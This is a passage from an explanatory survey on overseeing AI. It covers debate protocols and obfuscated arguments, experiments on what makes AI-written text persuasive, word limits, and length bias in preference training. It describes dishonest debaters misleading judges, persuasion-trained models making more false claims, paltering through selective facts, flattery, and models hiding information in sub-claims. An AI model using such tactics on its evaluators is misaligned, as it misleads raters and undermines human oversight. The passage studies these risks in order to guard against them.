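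The loss could be large. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. A debater can take a judge through a calculation one step at a time. It is much less clear how to do that for a pattern a model has learned from millions of examples.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the parts of the scheme fit together. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they did it by following instructions they didn't understand, their good intentions would not affect the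 result, because none of them could tell what the method was for. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language.

Yudkowsky also expects a group that searches for whatever earns its members' approval to find ways of manipulating them, which is the risk that small pieces were supposed to remove. Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning people can carry out a harmful search, and his plan depends on improving the group's abilities without that kind of search. He thinks they disagree about how far mental work can be divided, which experiments on simple tasks could help settle.

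### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

Bob wins the prime-counting debate only if he knows which half Alice has miscounted. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that an honest debater often won't know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano had run debates with human players and judges, mainly on physics questions that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive.

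Dishonest players found several ways to mislead the judge, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response. To prevent evasive answers, they had each player state a set of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. If each claim was true but together they were misleading, the opponent could dispute whether they supported the answer. For ambiguous statements, they devised a rule meant for AI debaters, under which the opponent could question a saved copy of the model that made the statement. The copy wouldn't be shown which part of the argument the debate had moved on to.

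The researchers had no rule that could stop obfuscated arguments, where both players know that the conclusion is wrong but the argument is too large for either to find the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest player can still claim that it has no factors, then split the range of possible factors in two and claim that neither part contains one. The honest player knows that one of these claims is false, but showing which one would require progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If the judge keeps picking smaller ranges at random, they will almost always end up with one that really contains no factors.

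Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since the honest player could explain why the fast test is easier to check. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. To build one, the dishonest player starts with a wrong answer and picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The player argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the chances were independent, ten such sub-claims would all be true only about once in 1,000 tries, so the argument almost certainly relies on a false sub-claim, but the player doesn't know which one.

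Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two of them, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

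### Estimating where the flaw might be

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in 2024. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way may be too long for the AI to produce, even when its own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the small pieces but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. They break that sub-claim down in the same way, and so on until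 a person judges the last piece.

In the last round, Alice's reward is s(v − p), where p is the probability Bob gave the claim, v is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she made no objection. Bob loses whatever she gains. In earlier rounds, v comes from Bob's probabilities for the new sub-claims, so Alice can also gain if he contradicts himself. At the start, she also gets a reward if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first estimate.

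Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the answer is wrong. Alice can't gain on average by betting against any of his numbers. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to name the false sub-claim and would usually have picked the wrong one.

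But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true answer. If an honest argument depends on all 100 of its steps, he can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still claim that exactly one is false. Alice knows that every step is true, yet she can win only 0.01 by betting on any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100.

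Arguments that draw on many separate pieces of evidence do better. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. The claim fails only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

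If an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. Against a dishonest Alice, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where P is the share of her answers that are correct. This second result holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability reduces usefulness but not safety. Because the result limits only the average, the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

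Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob needs only a limited amount of extra computation, but their bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about 134 million for nine. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so developers can't run it and have to hope that training produces him. They must also rely on people to judge the final pieces correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

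Some risks remain even if the debaters follow the rules. They might hide information in the sub-claims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters can disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest ones, and the protocol still rejects honest arguments that are unstable. She conceded that the honest players in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

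The first test to train models on the full protocol used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with known answers. The training failed, and the researchers traced this to conditions that the theory assumes but the trained models didn't meet. They concluded that the test's scale was not the only cause.

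## Which features of AI-written text change people's minds?

Cutting an argument into short statements protects a judge only if the statements leave out whatever would have misled the judge. Developers choosing an output restriction therefore need to know which features of a text mislead people. Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants who discussed politics or answered quiz questions, so it applies only loosely to people who rate AI answers for a living.

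### Experiments on 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) is the largest study. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to take and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

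The experiments don't measure exploitability directly, because political opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect. They come close in one respect, because the researchers chose the model's side in advance and the model argued for that side regardless of its merits.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | +2.94 (GPT-4o), +3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
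| Persuasion reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Persuasion reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

The persuasion reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This kind of persuasion training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from moving opinions by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Preference training applies similar pressure, but it selects for ratings instead of changes of opinion.

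Prompting alone raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told only to "be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.34 points, and one told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Two techniques from research on political persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

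Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried it in three ways and gave some models participants' age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion, but no version added more than one point. Hiding an evaluator's identity from the model would therefore be a weak protection on its own.

The comparison with a single message matters for preference training because evaluators often rate a finished answer without replying to it. Based on the figures, the 200-word message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. Some of the remaining effect may come from the length of the conversations, which averaged seven turns and left room for many more facts. A month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of their change of opinion.

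### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count fact-checkable claims, whether true or false, and found 466,769. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (correlation of 0.87). The number of such claims in a message or conversation is its claim density, which the researchers called information density.

Claim density was the feature most consistently correlated with persuasion. The prompt to use facts produced the most claims and the largest change of opinion. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation averaged 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are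 compatible with almost any positive correlation. Across all conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

That slope, 0.30 points per claim, gives a rough estimate of how much the number of claims could explain. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model picked out as likely to be the most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across the whole study. The 16.5 extra claims would account for 5.0 of the 6.5 extra points. The slope explains much less of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which would be worth about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Either the reward model also favoured something else, perhaps better-chosen claims, or the slope doesn't carry over from prompts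 to training.

Telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reused that instruction with models that argued about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less persuasive.

### More claims, and more false ones

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims accurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The persuasion reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about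 two points.

In the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

False claims do not seem to have made the text more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If the pattern holds, fact-checking would make a model's answers more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

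### Correlates, mediators and causes

A correlate of persuasion is a feature that tends to be more common in persuasive text, but removing it may not make the text less persuasive. For instance, long answers might persuade people only because models write at length about subjects they know well.

A mediator is a step in a causal chain. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to an AI persuader (X = 1) or a human one (X = 0). They then record the number of claims M and the change of opinion Y. The simplest model of mediation has two equations:

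M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

The AI's total effect is c′ + ab, where ab is the part that passes through the number of claims (M) and c′ is everything else. Because the researchers assigned X at random, they can estimate the total effect and a (the effect of X on M) without bias. They did not randomly assign M, so b (the link between M and persuasion) is only a correlation. If well-informed persuaders make both more claims and better ones, the estimate of b will include some of the effect of quality.

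An output restriction changes a feature of the text, so a developer needs evidence from experiments that vary that feature at random and hold the rest of the text fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the prompt, so they can say that the prompt caused a change in persuasion. They did not separately vary the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the length, tone and relevance of what a model writes.

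### Length and conviction in a quiz

A second line of research suggests that confident wording changes people's minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with right answers, which makes its experiment closer to the rating of AI output. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an option the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success.

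People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong option and to 55.1% when Claude did. Overall, participants chose the option Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the option a human argued for 59.9% of the time.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14. Its sentences were twice as long, and its vocabulary was harder. Liu and colleagues tested five features one at a time to see whether each helped explain Claude's advantage. Maximisers, such as "completely", express the extreme of a scale, while boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree. Hedges are words like "maybe".

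| Feature | Claude compared with people | Effect through this feature, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | More | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) |
| Maximisers | More | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) |
| Boosters | Fewer | 0.05 (−0.77 to 0.94) |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.41 (−1.19 to 0.32) |
| Positive sentiment | No clear difference | −0.15 (−0.52 to 0.11) |

When Liu and colleagues put all five into one model, only maximisers remained statistically significant, at 1.41 points. They concluded that Claude's willingness to make extremely confident claims may help to explain its advantage. But word count had a larger estimated effect in the same model, 4.84 points out of a total of 7.93, and wasn't statistically significant because its interval was wide (−1.42 to 10.89). Claude nearly always wrote far more than people did, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of Claude's other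 features. The result is weak evidence about length and shouldn't be taken to show that length doesn't matter.

The evidence on conviction is also limited. Nobody varied the tone of a message while keeping its content the same, and the software counted words without regard to context. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximisers more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. It was more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers.

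Emotion was a weak explanation. More positive messages won more compliance, but Claude's messages were no more positive than people's. The analysis measured only positive and negative wording, so it can't rule out subtler appeals to fear or sympathy.

Claude's advantage also shrank as participants answered more questions, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants who had firmly kept a right answer against Claude's advice followed its advice less afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Evaluators who rate many answers from one model might learn similar caution if they notice some of its errors.

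### Features that come as a bundle

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that confidence is hard to separate from other qualities of writing. They asked people to write paragraphs about political issues, then had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produce versions that the writers could edit. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also found the AI-assisted paragraphs slightly less angry.

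In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion by 1.41 points more than the human ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed how the writing came across a lot, and zero where it had barely changed it. The altered impressions may have caused the extra persuasion. However, AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so some of the larger gap may reflect poor human writing.

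Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop AI from making writers' political views seem more extreme. An instruction in the prompt had no significant effect. They then trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to choose among several drafts. This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, but it also removed 27.3% of the added confidence and 26.9% of the added clarity. Suppressing a persuasive tone could likewise make answers harder to understand.

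*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,500 persuasive texts by people with AI versions of each, using 196 linguistic features. The AI texts generally had less repetition and a larger share of content words, such as nouns and adjectives. This fits the findings on claim density, but the study didn't measure how readers reacted to the texts, and the same differences may exist between AI and human writing of any kind.

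### Does AI text persuade more on average?

Dense, confident prose is probably not persuasive in every setting, because if it were, AI should usually persuade people more than human writers do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.048 to 0.093).

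The results of the comparisons varied far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates the share of variation that reflects real differences between studies, was 76%. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation was related to the choice of AI model, the subject, or whether people could reply to the persuader. None of these was significant on its own. When they included all three in one statistical model, the AI advantage was 0.49 standard deviations smaller for single messages than for conversations. They warn that this model, which estimates six coefficients from 12 data points, may overfit.

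The search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence about current models. It also compares AI with people and doesn't isolate any feature of the text. The variation is more useful because it suggests that a restriction tested on one kind of task may work differently on another.

### Why a ban on rhetoric leaves the facts alone

Suppose 25 true and checkable facts favour the right answer to a question and 15 favour the wrong one. A model arguing for the wrong answer lists ten of those 15 in plain prose. Its answer contains no flattery, superlatives or appeals to emotion, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

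An evaluator who mistook the ten facts for a random sample of the evidence would be badly misled, because ten facts drawn at random would all favour the wrong answer only once in about 282,000 draws. With a limit of five facts, this would happen once in 219 draws, so the case for the wrong answer would look weaker but would still mislead. The evaluator needs a rule about which facts must appear, or an opponent who can supply some of the other 25.

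This is paltering, which harmed buyers most in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, and a rule against rhetoric doesn't touch it.

Persuasive rhetoric is also hard to filter out. Modzelewski and colleagues asked models to rewrite persuasive texts to make the persuasion subtler, and the rewrites used "might" more often and relied on neutral statements. Four language models then tried to tell persuasive texts from other texts, and their scores averaged 20% lower on the subtle rewrites than on the human originals. A filter built this way would catch enthusiastic language but miss subtler persuasion.

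The table below shows which features the main restrictions remove from what the evaluator sees. "Yes" means that the restriction removes the feature, and "partly" means that some of it can remain. The entries are inferences from how each restriction works. The last column is for the case where the evaluator sees only the checker's result.

| Feature | Evidence that it changes minds | Length cap | Template | Closed list | Ban on rhetoric | Evidence only | Machine check |
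|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim count | Strongest correlate | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Confident tone | Possible mediator | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Emotion | Doesn't explain AI's advantage | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Structure | AI differs from people, effect unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Interactivity | Manipulated, but along with amount of text | No | No | No | No | No | No |
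| Selective facts | Harmed simulated buyers most | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Structure here includes the order of points, the complexity of sentences, and layout, about which evaluators have their own preferences. As in the beam example, a template can counter the selective use of facts if it has a field for the fact the model would otherwise omit. A machine check can also counter it if people decide what the check must test. The closed list prevents the selective use of facts only because it excludes all facts.

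None of the six restrictions stops an evaluator from asking the model another question, so developers would need a separate rule that allows only one reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the length cap by limiting an AI to messages of human length and speed.

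## How much persuasion does a word limit remove?

A word limit seems to remove less than half of an AI's persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues cut an AI's messages to about a fifth of their usual length and slowed its replies, the AI kept roughly 70% of its effect on readers' opinions. The test was part of a series of four experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations.

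### An AI held to human length

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy and whether to raise the state pension age. They measured persuasion much as the 2025 *Science* study did, in points out of 100 relative to a control group. Nobody told readers whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

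The AI models were more persuasive than members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers, for example, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more. The debaters lost even though they could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. They lost again after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments.

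One possible reason is that no person can type as fast as an AI. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI constrained to write and reply at roughly the debaters' pace.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before replying | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
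| Effect on opinion | About 13.9 points | About 9.7 points |

The constrained AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller. Subtracting this from the average effect of 13.9 points leaves 9.7 points, or 70% of the average. Both results are estimates because the 13.9 is pooled across experiments.

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that length and speed explain most of the AI's advantage over them. It was still a strong persuader, with an estimated effect of 9.7 points compared with the canvassers' 6.9, although the two were not tested in the same experiment.

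### What the shorter messages lost

The constraint removed 81% of the words in each message but only 68% of the claims in each conversation. If conversations in both conditions had the same number of turns, the constrained AI made about 1.7 times as many claims per word. In a conversation of six turns, the median for these experiments, it would have made about two claims per message instead of six. A word limit therefore removes a smaller share of the claims than of the words, because the model can use its remaining words for claims.

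Persuasion fell by even less, about 30%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This means that each halving of the number of claims removes about the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 is 1.6 halvings, and each removed about 2.6 points. Removing the other 9.7 points would take almost four more halvings and leave less than one claim per conversation.

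That is an extrapolation from two conditions that differed in more than their claims, so the exact figure means little. The shape of the curve matters more for choosing a limit. The 25 claims that the constraint removed accounted for 4.2 points, while the 12 that remained may have accounted for more than twice that. At a constant 0.30 points per claim, the estimate from the 2025 *Science* study, the loss would have been 7.5 points.

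The R² of 0.89 also overstates how tight the link would be for individual readers, because each data point is the average of a whole condition, such as all conversations with canvassers, and averaging hides most of the differences between people. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, the gap between AI and human persuaders shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of claims. This fits the idea that the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own.

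Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit, with an R² of 0.75, so inaccurate claims may also have helped persuade people. Readers generally failed to notice inaccuracy. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A word limit can reduce the number of false claims by reducing claims of every kind, but it does not help readers tell which of the remaining claims are false.

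Readers also rated their conversation partner on seven questions. The constraint most reduced how strong the partner's arguments seemed and how much readers felt they had learned, each by about 11.8 points. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while the partner seemed 7.5 points more human. So the constraint mainly reduced the information readers felt they were getting, and had less effect on rapport.

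In preference training, an evaluator who compares a short answer with an unrestricted one may choose the long answer because it seems better argued, and training will then reward breaking the limit. Developers can avoid this by applying the same limit to both answers.

### Fifty-one words on average

The researchers wanted the constrained AI to match the debaters' average of 51 words per message. They asked for this in the prompt, but the models obeyed only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the requested length every day, using this formula for day t:

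ℓ_t = (E − p_t·M_t) / (1 − p_t)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of the planned conversations already collected. The result, ℓ_t, is the average length the remaining messages need for the overall average to reach E.

Suppose a model has averaged 61 words by the halfway point. To bring the overall average down to 51, the length requested in the prompt is set to (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. If the model keeps overshooting and its average is still 57 after 80% of the conversations, the requested length falls to 27. Each correction comes a day late because it is based on messages the model has already sent.

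The method gives a fair comparison with the debaters, whose messages also varied in length. But the experiment tested an average of 55 words, and individual messages could be much longer or shorter. It therefore provides little evidence about a strict 55-word limit on every message, which would have ruled out the longest ones.

### From survey participants to evaluators

The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show how much of the 4.2 points came from the word limit. Six replies at 92 seconds each meant more than nine minutes of waiting. The shorter messages alone would have removed less than 4.2 points if the wait bored readers, or more if it helped the AI by making it seem more human. Evaluators in preference training normally read finished answers, so only the effect of length matters for them.

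As in the 2025 study, the questions had no right answers, so the constraint may have removed some sound information that should have changed readers' minds. A 30% fall in persuasion therefore doesn't imply a 30% fall in exploitability. An evaluator checking a calculation might also read more sceptically, or have less time, than a survey participant chatting about the monarchy.

The models followed a prompt and had not been trained to persuade within the word limit. Preference training would repeatedly reward the short answers that earned the highest ratings, which could teach a model to choose its two claims per message for their persuasive effect. The share of persuasion that remains under a word limit could then be higher than 70%.

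Dropouts are a smaller concern. In the second experiment, 4.3% of matched readers left before giving a final opinion, and the rate differed between conditions. The AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders in a check that accounted for this.

The fourth experiment gives a reason to think that a word limit may not affect opinions and actions in the same way. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence.

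The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, but readers rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the survey. The gaps were largest for getting them to plan how they would give (15.0 points) and for building from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points). Asking for a commitment takes far fewer words than presenting evidence, so a word limit might hinder it less. The donation experiment had no constrained AI to test this. The question matters for evaluators who approve an agent's actions, because they too are asked to do something, not just to hold an opinion.

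In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited readers from all four experiments to a follow-up survey, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments, 5 months after the canvassers' policy conversations and 4.5 months after the donations. The opinion changes had faded substantially, whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis. Fading offers little protection in preference training, because evaluators give their ratings within minutes and the model learns from them even if the evaluators later have doubts.

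### A single sentence in place of a conversation

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about readers who judge right and wrong answers. Its third experiment removed the argument altogether, which goes further than a word limit.

The 420 participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. An AI then advised them on five of those questions. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always backed the wrong answer.

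Half the students could chat with the AI for up to five minutes, while the other half saw one sentence that named an answer as correct without giving a reason. Some students also learned the right answer after each question. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Feedback after each question | AI's first four answers | Conversation | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
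| Yes | All right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | All wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | All right | 38% | 19% |
| No | All wrong | 48% | 16% |
| All students | | 42% | 17% |

Each of the eight groups had only 39 to 61 students, so the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance, but the overall difference is clear. Removing the argument prevented about three-fifths of the switches to a wrong answer and cut the average shift in confidence from 39 points to 20.

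The remaining 17% is high for a message with no argument. Every group received advice, so a few students may have changed their minds without being persuaded by it. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a random switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence. At 95% confidence that is 2.5%, so chance leaves most of the 17% unexplained. Part of the 20-point shift in confidence is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each student's most confident answer, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time.

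The two rows without feedback are the closest to preference training, where evaluators seldom find out whether they were right. In those rows, the AI's record made no significant difference, even when it had been wrong four times in a row. When evaluators got feedback, a record of wrong answers counted against the AI in both formats. The lowest figure in the table, 6%, is for feedback combined with the one-sentence answer.

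Another drawback of the one-sentence answer was that it was no more persuasive when it was true than when it was false. In the first two experiments, by contrast, students who disagreed with the AI on their first question, which was one they felt confident about, were persuaded 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. The conversation seems to have given them something to check against what they knew. On questions where they felt unsure, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

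Jones and colleagues also analyzed the AI's messages and found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. This is only a correlation, but 55 words is more than enough room to flatter someone.

### When one model persuades another

Researchers can test many length limits cheaply if a language model acts as the reader. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested ten limits, from 30 to 300 words. They used five small open models and questions from TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, another defended a wrong answer with emotion and complete confidence, and a third chose between them. The first two copies had the same word limit.

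Their measure gives more weight to confident mistakes. It divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts. If a judge gives three verdicts with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the last is wrong, the score is 0.5/2.0, or 25%, although a third of the verdicts are wrong.

Most of the models scored best with limits of 90 to 120 words. At 30 to 60 words they made more confident mistakes, perhaps because the honest answer had too little room for an explanation. Above 120 words the results differed by model, with Mistral 7B's score getting worse again and Phi-4's staying fairly low. If people behaved the same way, a very tight limit could leave them easier to mislead than a moderate one, at least where an honest and a dishonest answer compete. But the measure combines errors with confidence, so a better score could also mean that the judge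 was wrong just as often but less confident.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and had another model argue for a wrong option under different token limits. Persuasion mostly rose with the limit, though not at every step.

The researchers then tested what the extra length contributed. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers could show this reasoning to the target model, hide it, or replace it with something else.

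| Added to the persuader's answer | Target switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Real reasoning added 19.5 percentage points, and meaningless padding added 16.0. Content still mattered. Adding another model's reasoning, which could contradict the persuader's conclusion, made the answer less persuasive than adding nothing.

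The main reason to doubt that such experiments tell us much about people is that they tested models. A person who received several hundred meaningless symbols would probably suspect a fault, so a token limit may protect a model from something that would not have fooled a human reader. People also need time and attention to read, and they skim, which a model does not do in the same way. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the judge came from the same model family as the two writers and may have seen the public questions during training. Zhao and colleagues note that they measured changes of answer in mostly single-turn exchanges, and that their design always put the right answer first and the wrong one last. Swapping the two kept the overall pattern but changed the rates.

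The results bear more directly on preference training when a model replaces the human evaluator. Length itself can persuade such an evaluator, and a limit would remove much of that advantage. Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't restrict length, which was to tell the target model to check each message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported claims. This made several models harder to mislead, but the researchers warn that it can also stop a model that is wrong from accepting a correction.

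## Do ratings improve when length and formatting are discounted?

Developers can leave answers unchanged and instead adjust the ratings to subtract the advantage that length and formatting bring. Corrections like this have made public rankings of models harder to inflate with padding. They have had mixed results in training, and several recent reward models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

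### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Even if evaluators favour longer answers only slightly, preference training can amplify this bias, as it does their other shortcuts. Reward models learn to favour length especially easily because it is simpler to detect than correctness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured each stage of preference training on three public datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack infers preferences from users' votes on technical answers, and RLCD pairs a model's replies to prompts for good answers with its replies to prompts for bad ones.

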